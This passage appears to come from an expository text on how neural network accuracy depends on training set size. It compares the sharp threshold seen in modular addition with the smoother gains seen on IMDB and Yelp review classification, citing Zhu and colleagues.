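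Accuracy rose much more smoothly with the amount of data on IMDB and Yelp reviews than in arithmetic. In Zhu and colleagues' runs on addition modulo 113, accuracy stayed below 50% with 1,500 examples but reached nearly 100% with 2,000. On IMDB, accuracy was already about 67% when the training set was smaller than what they call the critical size, and it rose gradually to about 80%. On Yelp, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. They suggest that larger datasets and more complicated representations smooth the change. Another likely reason is that a review contains many separate clues to its rating. A network can learn common clues from few examples but needs many to learn rare ones, so there need not be a single amount of data at which it begins to generalize.

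Neither a smooth curve nor a steep one at a single system size can settle the order of the transition, and for text it is unclear what the system size should be. Network width is a doubtful choice because it moves the data threshold in different directions on different tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that wider networks needed more data on IMDB, whereas on modular addition they need less.

Newer work on dataset size mostly addresses other questions. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), for example, compares how quickly networks generalize from algorithmic training sets that are all large enough for them to do so.
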